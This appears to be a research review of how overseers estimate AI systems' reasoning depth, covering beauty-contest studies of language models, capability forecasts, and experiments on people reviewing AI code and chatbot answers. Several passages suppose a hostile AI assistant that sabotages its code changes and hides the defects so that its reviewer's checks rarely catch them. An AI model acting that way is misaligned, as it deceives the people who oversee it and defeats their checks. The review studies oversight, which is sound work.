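*Measuring higher-order rationality with belief control* reports a similar experiment in which students in Taiwan played two kinds of game against computers they knew to be fully rational, and against choices that other people had made. Against the computers, 85% of the 293 students reasoned at least as deeply as they did against people. The students also chose the equilibrium number in guessing games more often against the computers, by 13 to 16 percentage points. Even so, about 70% did not reach three steps of reasoning in both kinds of game, which suggests that knowing an opponent is fully rational does not enable a person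 to follow its reasoning.

Some students who reached the limit of their reasoning played safe. In one of the games, they could choose the option with the highest minimum payoff. Among students who reasoned two steps, 42.5% chose it against the computers and 24.4% against people. Among those who reasoned one step, the figures were 25.2% and 19.7%. The comparison is rough, because a student could be in the one-step group against people and the two-step group against computers. But it suggests that some people neither think harder nor give up when they can't predict an opponent, and instead protect themselves.

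### Seeing plots in simple behaviour

Self-protection is sensible if the other party really is scheming, but a person who assumes too many steps of reasoning may see schemes that aren't there. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, give the example of a friend who doesn't wave back in the street. The friend may not have seen you. If you assume they reasoned more deeply, you may conclude that they saw you and chose to ignore you, or even followed you there to upset you.

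Researchers explored this in simulations of a 12-round bargaining game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of some money. If the receiver rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The simplest bargaining sender doesn't think about the receiver. It begins by offering nothing, raises its offer after a rejection and lowers it after an acceptance. A receiver that recognises this pattern can reject offers until they improve. Other senders make offers at random. Rejecting one of their offers doesn't change later ones, so the receiver does best to accept any offer that meets its minimum.

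A more cunning sender can exploit this by opening with an offer that looks random. Once the receiver concludes that bargaining is pointless, the sender makes the smallest offers it can. A receiver that reasons more deeply anticipates the trick, keeps rejecting low offers and gets better ones. Its suspicion helps here because the sender does reason deeply.

The same receiver does badly against simple senders. It needs about five rounds to recognise a truly random sender, compared with two for the shallower receiver, because a random offer might be part of a deception. It makes a worse mistake against the simple bargaining sender, whose low opening offers don't match the trick it expects. It concludes that these offers are random and accepts most of them, and never tries the rejections that would have raised the offers and shown it to be wrong.

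These are simulations without human data, and Alon and colleagues built the deep receiver so that it could not consider the simple bargaining sender. The results show the effects of excessive suspicion but don't measure how common it is in people. Suspicion also depended on how the receiver interpreted randomness. When all the players' choices were noisier, the deep receiver attributed random offers to a harmless but erratic sender. This suggests that an overseer would read strange code as a planted flaw only if she assumed the assistant had written it that way on purpose.

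People can also become suspicious without thinking their opponent reasons deeply. In *ℵ-IPOMDP*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) gave shallow players in similar simulations a way to notice when an opponent was behaving unexpectedly. Such a player can't work out how a deeper opponent is deceiving it, but it can switch to a defensive strategy, which reduced exploitation in two games. If the detection is too sensitive, it also produces false suspicions. An overseer who checks everything may therefore believe the system reasons deeply, or may only have noticed that something looks odd.

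### Shared aims, hostile aims and futile resistance

An overseer who overestimates how deeply an AI system reasons may defer to it or guard against it more, probably depending on what she thinks it is trying to do. If she thinks it shares her aims, its apparent depth is a reason to trust its output. If she thinks it is hostile, that depth makes it seem more dangerous, and she should guard against it more unless resistance looks futile.

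Only parts of this have been tested. Agranov and colleagues, and Alaoui and Penta, show that many players choose differently depending on how deeply they believe their opponent reasons. But the opponents in those studies were competitors or had separate interests, and players could not defer to them. Ferraz and Houf changed the description of a rival and found that people bid less aggressively, possibly because they thought competing was futile. The link between excessive depth and suspicion comes from simulations. None of these studies varied both the depth and the aims of the other party, and none involved checking its work.

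The checking rule shows how the condition could work for the programmer. Suppose again that a defect costs $1,000 and a check costs $20. She can also override the assistant by writing the code herself, which costs $150 of her time and, for simplicity, always works. The invented percentages below represent four beliefs she might hold.

| What she believes about the assistant | Chance of a defect | Chance that a check finds it | Expected cost of accepting unchecked | Expected cost of checking | Cheapest choice |
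|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares her aims, shallow | 8% | 50% | $80 | $60 | Check |
| Shares her aims, deep | 3% | 50% | $30 | $35 | Accept |
| Hostile, shallow | 20% | 50% | $200 | $120 | Check |
| Hostile, deep | 20% | 5% | $200 | $210 | Override |

When a code reviewer believes an AI assistant reasons more deeply, she stops checking its code, whether the assistant is friendly or hostile. She accepts a friendly assistant's code because she expects few defects. If the assistant is hostile, she expects many defects but doubts that she could find them, so she refuses the code altogether. An experiment that recorded only whether people checked would not distinguish these two responses.

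She would accept code from an assistant she thought hostile only if refusing it also seemed too costly. If writing the code herself cost $250, her cheapest choice would be to accept the assistant's code unchecked, at an expected cost of $200.

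## Whether AI systems reason less deeply than people believe

Whether people overestimate AI systems depends on how deeply the systems reason. Researchers have measured language models' strategic depth many times since 2023. Their results range from no strategic reasoning to guesses that match the equilibrium, partly because the studies tested different models in different ways.

### Language models in the beauty contest

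In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) gave five models 16 versions of the beauty contest that people had played in earlier experiments. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model answered each version 50 times, and the prompt described the model's opponents.

The models adjusted their guesses to these descriptions. In a 24-player game with p = 1/2, Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 5.4 on average against people who had scored well on a test of reflective thinking, and 21.0 against people who had scored badly. The models also tended to guess lower than people. In five of the six versions with a published human average, all five models averaged below it. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of such studies, reports a similar tendency in other games, where models are usually fairer, more cooperative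 or closer to equilibrium than people.

The table gives average guesses with p = 2/3. The second column of guesses comes from the same game as the first, with the prompt rewritten in synonyms.

| | 18 players, mixed undergraduates | Same game, reworded | 18 players, first-year economics students | 2 players, first-year economics students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 36.7 | – | 29.3 | 35.6 |
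| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 18.7 | 26.1 | 26.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 | 33.5 | 23.7 | 23.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 17.0 | 20.6 | 21.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 | 7.5 | 23.3 | 22.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 | 6.6 | 15.9 | 18.7 |

A lower guess was not necessarily better. Against 17 people who average 36.7, the best guess is about 24. The two GPT models came within two points of their targets, while Llama missed by about 20. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* says the study shows that models play "too smart" and lose because they expect too much logic from people. That description fits Llama's result in this game much better than GPT-4o's.

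The two-player game is a better test of whether a model has understood the rules, because a player who chooses 0 can never lose. None of the models consistently chose 0. Their average guesses were within three points of their guesses against 17 students of the same kind, so they apparently missed that having only one opponent changes the game. People often miss this too. In the original experiment, 10% of the undergraduates and 37% of an audience of academics chose 0.

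### Why the measurements disagree

Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, placed models between levels 0 and 1 in the beauty contest, below the usual results for people. Those models are probably older than most of the ones Alekseenko and colleagues tested, since Lu had released a working paper on the subject in 2024. The guesses of 50 by ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 came from a similar period.

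How deeply a model reasons depends on its size as well as its age. In Nagel's game with p = 2/3, Alekseenko and colleagues found that a Llama model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) guessed 53.0 on average, and one with 405 billion guessed 17.7. The guesses did not fall with every increase in size, since the 8-billion model guessed higher than the 3-billion one.

Prompt wording can matter as much as either. Rewriting the prompt raised GPT-4o mini's average guess from 22.2 to 33.5, which corresponds to a drop from level 2 to level 1. The original prompt also described each model as belonging to the same group as its opponents, with the same skills and education. A guess of 22 may therefore reflect how the model portrays a student rather than how far it could reason if asked to win.

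A model's estimated level also depends on the game. Liu and colleagues tested six language models in 15 games with two or three options per player. They estimated GPT-4o's average level at 1.1 or 1.2, depending on the statistical model, and GPT-4o mini's at 0.7 or 0.6. Yet both guessed about 22 in the beauty contest above, as a level-2 player would. GPT-4o mini's estimated level fell to 0.3 or 0.05 when it discussed the game with another copy of itself before choosing, and rose to 1.0 or 1.2 when it was instead shown the record of earlier rounds.

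So how deeply GPT-4o mini reasons, even about other players, depends on the prompt. An overseer who assumed a single depth would overestimate it for some prompts and underestimate it for others.

### Guesses against humans and against AIs

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, asked 28 models to play a number-guessing game against humans, against other AI models, and against AI models "like you". Each model played each version 50 times in October 2025. Twenty-one models guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans. The median guess across those 21 was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI.

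Twelve models had a median guess of exactly 0 against AIs: o1, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, three versions each of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and Claude Haiku 4.5. Nine others, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also lowered their guesses against AIs but did not reach 0 in both AI versions. The remaining seven were mostly older or smaller models. Against everyone, the median was 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 33 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0 for GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-4.1 nano's result probably doesn't show perfect reasoning against AIs or poor judgement against people, although it looks like both.

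Kim calls the adjustment self-awareness and concludes that models rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans. There is little support for the claim that they rank themselves above other AIs. Guesses fell by only 1.15 points on average when the opponents were described as "AI models like you" instead of "other AI models", and the median didn't change for most of the 21 models. A model that guesses lower against copies of itself also doesn't necessarily think highly of itself, since identical players who choose the same number tie whatever the number is.

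The difference between humans and AIs is much larger and deserves more weight. A guess of 20 is sensible against people, who typically average between 20 and 35. A guess of 0 against AIs is right only if they also choose very low numbers, and it would lose in a large group of models like GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model could also produce 0 from memory, since the beauty contest and its solution appear in many textbooks.

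### Whether models adapt as a game goes on

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, June 2026) examined whether a model keeps the same level of reasoning throughout a repeated game. It tested only Qwen 2.5, an openly available model family from 2024, in six sizes. In the game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor with fewer tokens. People in an earlier experiment cut their contributions by 0.91 tokens a round over ten rounds. The models' contributions tended to hold steady or rise at every size, and the largest model generally kept contributing even when the prompt identified the final round.

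Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed contribution level that their training ties to a type of game, rather than reasoning as the game proceeds. But steady generosity could produce the same pattern. The versions trained to follow instructions contributed more at the start, which suggests that this training had made them more cooperative. Teo notes that stronger models in another study stopped cooperating in the last round, so the finding may not extend beyond small, older models.

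Teo's beauty contest results also show that a single guess is weak evidence of how deeply a model reasons. The largest model guessed 44.4 every time, or close to it. That is less than one step of reasoning if counted from 50, but exactly two steps if counted from 100. A smaller model guessed about 44.5 when its parameters were stored with 8 bits each and 0.9 when they were compressed to 4 bits. The lower guess presumably does not mean that compression made the model reason more deeply.

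Newer models have adapted better in a different game. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the openly available GPT-OSS 120B play 300-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 15 simple programs, all with patterns that an attentive opponent could exploit. The strongest models won more often than the 411 people who played the same programs, and succeeded against more complex programs.

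Wang and colleagues then used an automated search to find short programs that predict each player's moves. The program that fitted Gemini 2.5 Pro modelled its opponent in more detail than the one that fitted people. A program can predict moves without matching how the player chose them, and success in this game depends more on spotting patterns than on reasoning about what the opponent expects. Still, the result counts against any general claim that models reason less deeply about opponents than people do, as do the Blotto tournaments, where the strongest models beat the average person.

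### From observation to belief to action

An overseer often judges an assistant by its explanation, but a model can represent or state something correctly and then fail to act on it. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied this problem in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained simple statistical tools, called probes, to read facts about a game, such as how often the opponent chose each option, from a model's internal activity. They then compared these readings with the model's answers when asked and with its actions.

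The readings were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five comparisons, so a model's explanation can understate what the model has picked up. But the internal information became less accurate when a conclusion required several steps, and as a game went on, the models adjusted too little to new evidence.

The models also made poor use of the information they had. In a repeated game with two options, the best reply to the probe's reading would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's choices achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. It would also have done better by acting on what it said about its opponent.

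In these games, the models were prompted to answer with only a single letter, which probably gave them less room to reason than a working assistant has. All three are also far from the strongest models of late 2026. Applying the gap to supervised work is an inference, but if it carries over, the payment assistant could explain correctly that two simultaneous retries might charge a customer twice and still write code that lets this happen. A programmer who judged the code by the explanation would then overestimate the assistant.

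### Beliefs that have become too low

The newest model named in these game experiments is GPT-5.1, from November 2025, and a year later OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2. An estimate of AI reasoning depth formed in 2024 may now be too low. The students who expected ChatGPT and Claude to find the equilibrium in April 2024 were wrong, but by October 2025 twelve of Kim's models typically chose the equilibrium, 0, when told their opponents were AIs. Anyone who still expected a chatbot to choose 50 would have underestimated most of them.

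The change is clearest outside games. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. The tasks are mostly in software. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. METR estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, an estimate that was accurate a year ago is now about ten times too low.

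Even specialists have trouble keeping up with AI progress. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at roughly 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, decided the prediction was much too low and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is closer to the first forecast, but the tasks had changed, so it can't show which forecast was better.

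In the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called the recent speed-up of AI research by AI "very unexpected" and brought their forecasts forward. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Even the forecaster among them who had expected the fastest progress had previously given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

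These forecasts came from experts who were not supervising an AI system. They show how quickly a considered opinion can become outdated, but not how many overseers now underestimate their AI assistants.

Underestimating an assistant also costs money. Suppose that the programmer's assistant used to put a defect in 40% of its changes and now does so in 3%. If the programmer still believes the old figure, then with the costs used earlier, she expects to lose $400 by accepting a change, $220 by checking it, and $150 by writing the code herself. She therefore writes it herself, which costs her $120 more per change than accepting the assistant's version, which would have cost $30 on average.

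If she believes the figure is 8% instead, she checks, and loses only $5 per change compared with accepting. She also sees how rarely she finds anything, so she may eventually correct her belief. If she always writes the code herself, she learns nothing about how good the assistant has become.

Underestimating a hostile system could be worse. Suppose an assistant sabotages 20% of its changes and hides the defects so well that its reviewer finds only 5% of them, though she thinks she finds half. She checks the changes, expecting a total cost of $120 per change, but the real cost averages $210, which is $60 more than writing the code herself. She relies on a check that hardly works because she underestimates the assistant's strategic depth.

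### What the best results conceal

METR's evaluation included tasks on which the models did badly, so its results don't justify a higher opinion of AI across the board. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An overseer who judged the models by their programming would overestimate them on both tasks.

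A time horizon is also easy to misread. A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails about half the tasks of that length. Of the 19 longest software tasks that Cotra describes, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this difference directly in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times. The ordinary score is the share of answers that are right. The stricter score is the probability that all 16 answers are right when four of the six answers to each variant in a family are drawn at random.

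A single wrong answer can make the two scores very different. Suppose a model gives 23 right answers out of 24 in a family. Its ordinary score is 96%. Its stricter score is 33%, because four answers drawn at random from the six for the variant with the error will include the wrong one two times out of three.

The five best models were GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon. They scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 93.4% and 73.7% on the same two measures, and the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 68.7% and 18.6%. In almost every family, every model gave at least one right answer. Someone who saw only a model's successes could reasonably conclude that it had mastered the task, but would be wrong about how it would perform on the next variant.

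Asking a question again would not always expose the weakness. All 16 of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers were right 92.4% of the time, compared with the 70% expected if each answer had independently had a 97.8% chance of being right. The figure was higher because the model's errors were concentrated on a few questions that it kept getting wrong. Across the models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model missed on all six attempts.

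These percentages do not describe ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. Individual people answered the original question in each family correctly 91% of the time, but nobody gave them the 16-answer test. Visual mistakes, which matter less to someone reviewing code, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On text alone, the best nine models scored between 83% and 97% on the stricter measure.

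Even so, the pattern of errors suggests why an overseer's intuition would mislead her. People found logical deduction hardest, but the models almost always got it right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models. An overseer might assume that a system good at hard logic can also count, because that assumption works fairly well for people.

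How deeply a model reasons also depends on its settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's stricter score on mathematical and symbolic questions was 97.5% when it was set to think at length and 55.1% at low effort. An overseer may not know which setting produced the output she is reviewing, and her opinion of the model's depth could be badly wrong if she formed it at a different setting.

### How sure an answer sounds

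If a system's reliability varies this much, an overseer needs to know which outputs to doubt. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared the probability that models assigned to their answers with the confidence of users who read those answers. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old. Users who saw the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Their confidence was also a poorer guide to which answers were right than the models' probabilities were.

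Longer explanations made users more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the explanations were reworded to reflect how sure the model was, both gaps narrowed. So the models had useful information about their errors that their normal wording left out, and users gave the models too much credit partly because of how the answers were written.

Newer models still differ in how they express doubt. When they answered incorrectly in Kelly and colleagues' test, Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives 39% of the time, Google's 14% and OpenAI's 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedges in correct answers, so a hedge may be a sign of error or only a habit of one company's models. An overseer who switches between companies' assistants could easily mistake a change in style for a change in reliability.

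## What people do when they review AI work

In several recent experiments, people were shown AI outputs and had to decide whether to rely on them. These experiments are closer to oversight than the games are, because nobody was competing against the system. In most of them, the researchers planted the errors themselves, so they knew which ones a careful reviewer should have caught.

### Defects that pass the tests

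*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment most like the payment-service example. In it, 36 programmers each worked on six short Python tasks, such as merging overlapping class bookings or totalling a member's charges. A coding agent wrote the code, and the programmers could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it in, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. For each programmer, two tasks had correct code, two had a defect that made the checks fail, and two had a silent defect, which the checks missed.

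The programmers fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, they were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one.

This may be over-crediting, but the programmer was rating her finished solution after whatever checks she had made, so her confidence could have been in the agent, in the tests or in herself. The programmers' actions are more informative. Dissanayake and colleagues traced each task through the messages, test runs and edits, and their counts show how the 43 failures came about.

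| What the programmer did | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it properly | 4 |

Few of these programmers had stopped checking altogether. In 14 of the 43 tasks, they looked for a specific problem and still fell short, which fits the view that their own limits held them back. The six tasks with no extra checks fit better with programmers overestimating the AI or not wanting to spend the time. The 23 tasks with general checks could fit any of the three explanations, because someone who only reruns the supplied example may expect to find nothing, may not know what else to try, or may not want to spend the time.

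The differences between tasks also suggest that the programmers' ability to find defects was limited. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance that should have been zero, and nine of 12 programmers fixed the defect. In the bookings task, the code merged two classes when one began as the other ended, and only one of 12 fixed it. Average confidence was high in both tasks, at 4.50 and 4.08. The same agent wrote both pieces of code, so the programmers' opinion of it is unlikely to explain the difference in fixes, and the second defect was probably just harder to find.

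More skilled programmers fixed more of their silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. This is only weak evidence against over-crediting as the main problem. Frequent users should have done better if experience reduced over-crediting, but people who rarely discover silent defects may learn little from experience.

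Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This difference is hard to interpret because more time may have helped them find defects, but they also needed time to fix the ones they found.

All three explanations appear in the interviews. One programmer said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort. Another knew what the code should produce but did not fully understand how it worked, and accepted it after running the tests. In an earlier set of interviews, a regular AI user described examining a system's work at first and then handing the work over "once I know it is doing a good job".

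### After a visible failure

When an agent's code fails its checks, a programmer has reason to think less of the agent. If her opinion of it affects how carefully she reviews its code, she should catch more silent defects afterwards. Dissanayake and colleagues found some sign of this. Programmers fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that failure briefly renews people's attention and that a single success can undo the effect.

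The one-in-11 figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It also fits their explanation less well than it first seems to. Programmers fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round. If a success merely returned people to their usual habits, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Differences in task difficulty did not explain the gap, but it could have arisen because the six people happened to be worse at finding defects. Across all tasks, programmers did about as well after a visible failure as before one.

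Feedback made a larger difference. Halfway through, the programmers saw how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They made extra checks about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91% of tasks), but recognised the defect more often in the second. Some may have lowered their opinion of the agent. One programmer reported suspecting "a trap in the questions" after failing a task that had seemed to go well. But they had also learned from the results that passing the checks was not enough, and had practised on three tasks. Their average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

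### Wrong answers from a chatbot

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people could consult a chatbot while solving puzzles. The experiments used seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions made the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation each time.

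The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, about two thirds of whom could use the chatbot. They consulted it on a little over half of the questions. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all three experiments, including the conditions designed to change people's behaviour, people followed the chatbot in 73.2% of the consultations where it was wrong, rejected its answer and found the right one in 19.7%, and rejected it but still answered wrongly in 7.1%.

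These percentages overstate the chatbot's influence, because people often give the same wrong answers without help. In the first experiment, people answered 45.8% of the questions correctly without the chatbot and 31.5% when a faulty chatbot was available, a drop of 14.3 percentage points. They consulted the faulty chatbot on 52.8% of the questions where it was available. If it affected their answers only when they consulted it, it lowered accuracy on the questions where they did so by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 percentage points, which is a large effect but far smaller than readers might infer from the 79.8% figure.

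Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people accept an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. But the experiments recorded whether people followed the chatbot, not how closely they checked its answers. Someone counts as having surrendered whether they worked through the puzzle and fell for the tempting answer or copied it without thinking. Wharton Executive Education (2026) summarises Shaw and Nave's wider theory, in which AI has become a third mode of human thinking alongside intuition and deliberation.

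Differences between participants may help explain why people follow wrong answers. After the puzzles, participants answered three questions about their trust in AI and took a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In the first experiment, people whose trust was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. If an average person follows wrong answers 80% of the time, someone with that much trust would follow them about 93% of the time, and someone with fluid intelligence one standard deviation above average would follow them about 48% of the time.

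In the second experiment, trust again predicted who followed wrong answers, but fluid intelligence did not. Both predicted this in the combined data, where a one standard deviation increase in trust went with 4.4 times the odds of following a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and answering correctly. The same increase in fluid intelligence multiplied those odds by 0.37, and a greater liking for effortful thought multiplied them by 0.46. These results offer some support to over-crediting (trust), own limits (fluid intelligence) and cost (liking for effortful thought). The link with trust was the most consistent, but people reported their trust after the puzzles, so some may have said they trusted the AI because they had just relied on it.

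The second experiment also gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. Participants followed wrong answers in 72.3% of consultations with the time limit and 74.6% without it. If people check less when checking is harder, the rate should have been higher with the limit. In the combined data, though, people under time pressure who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one. The time limit seems to have reduced people's ability to work out the answer more than their willingness to disagree with the chatbot.

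In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people who received neither pay nor feedback. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they had not just become suspicious of all its answers.

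This is the clearest evidence in the three experiments that people can be led to reject more wrong answers, but Shaw and Nave introduced pay and feedback together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Pay gives people a reason to make an effort, as the cost account requires. Feedback shows them that the chatbot is often wrong, which should correct an inflated opinion of it. The same treatment raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% on the one question that everybody answered without the chatbot, so at least part of the effect did not depend on opinions of AI.

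### When people are paid to investigate

If people accept wrong AI answers mainly because checking takes effort, paying them to investigate should help them catch many more. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to judge 48 questions each. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the freelancers gave an initial judgement, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching online while recording their screens. The researchers told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

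GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. After their research, the freelancers were right on 73% or 74%, depending on whether GPT-4 had also suggested points to look into. They would have done just as well by accepting every answer without reading it. A later group, who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer, was right about 75% of the time. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when those answers were wrong.

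The time and effort of checking do not explain these errors well, because the freelancers had agreed to check the answers and Recchia and colleagues paid them to do it. The freelancers may not have overestimated GPT-4 either. They knew roughly how reliable it was, and someone who cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones can do no better than accept them all. The simplest explanation is that they lacked the knowledge to check the answers, since few of them knew much about surgery or Lojban. Overestimating GPT-4 could still have contributed if people who expected it to be right read ambiguous evidence in its favour.

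### Visible reasoning as a cue to depth

Many AI systems show a record of their working, called a reasoning trace, or a summary of it. A long trace of plausible steps looks like direct evidence of deep reasoning, so it could lead people to overestimate the system. It could also help them judge the answer, because the steps may show an error.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on high school graduates with questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants mostly couldn't solve the questions, but knew enough mathematics and science to follow an explanation. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and each of the others also saw a different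 kind of supporting text.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The published figures vary slightly, so it is worth checking the second column against the overall accuracy. Since half the answers were wrong,

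wrong answers accepted = 1 + right answers accepted − 2 × accuracy

Palod and colleagues separately report that people shown a trace accepted 76.0% of right answers, which implies that they accepted about 55% of wrong ones (1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604). The same calculation gives 53% for people shown only the answer, 58% for those shown a one-sided argument and 47% for those shown arguments on both sides. By either method, people shown the trace accepted wrong answers at a rate within two percentage points of those shown only the answer.

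Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not the answers are right. Their figures support this for the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But the trace mainly raised acceptance of right answers, by about 15 points, so it seems to have given people some useful information. Of the answers people accepted, 41.9% were wrong when they saw a trace, compared with 47.3% when they saw no explanation.

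All of these comparisons are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of seven points, such as the apparent benefit of seeing arguments on both sides. But Recchia and colleagues found a similar benefit in a separate study of 192 people. Participants who read arguments for both possible answers did better when the AI was wrong, although their overall accuracy did not clearly improve.

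There is weak evidence that some readers treated the trace as a sign of good reasoning. Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not. Only 56% of the answers they accepted with a trace they found helpful were right. Palod and colleagues speculate that familiar problem-solving language leads readers to infer that the model reasoned well. But people who already think an answer is right may also be more likely to call its explanation helpful.

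Among people who saw only the answer, those who said they already knew the solution judged 80% of cases correctly, compared with about 47% for everyone else.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how well people notice flaws in the reasoning itself. Each of the 800 participants read one AI explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture and short text was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, and others had a planted flaw. Participants reported an error in 69% of the explanations that contradicted themselves and 66% of those with invented details, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations. When a step is missing, nothing on the page looks wrong, so the reader has to notice what isn't there.

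Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations. People reported errors in 40.5% of the confident explanations and 47.0% of the neutral ones. These averages appear to include the sound explanations, so a confident tone may have made people less inclined to report any error, whether or not it was real. People's willingness to trust the system with similar judgements was 2.70 on a scale from 1 to 7 for both tones. If the confident tone worked by raising people's opinion of the system, that rating should have been higher for the confident explanations. A single question may have been too crude to detect the difference, but the result suggests that confident wording can reduce scrutiny without making people think more highly of the AI.

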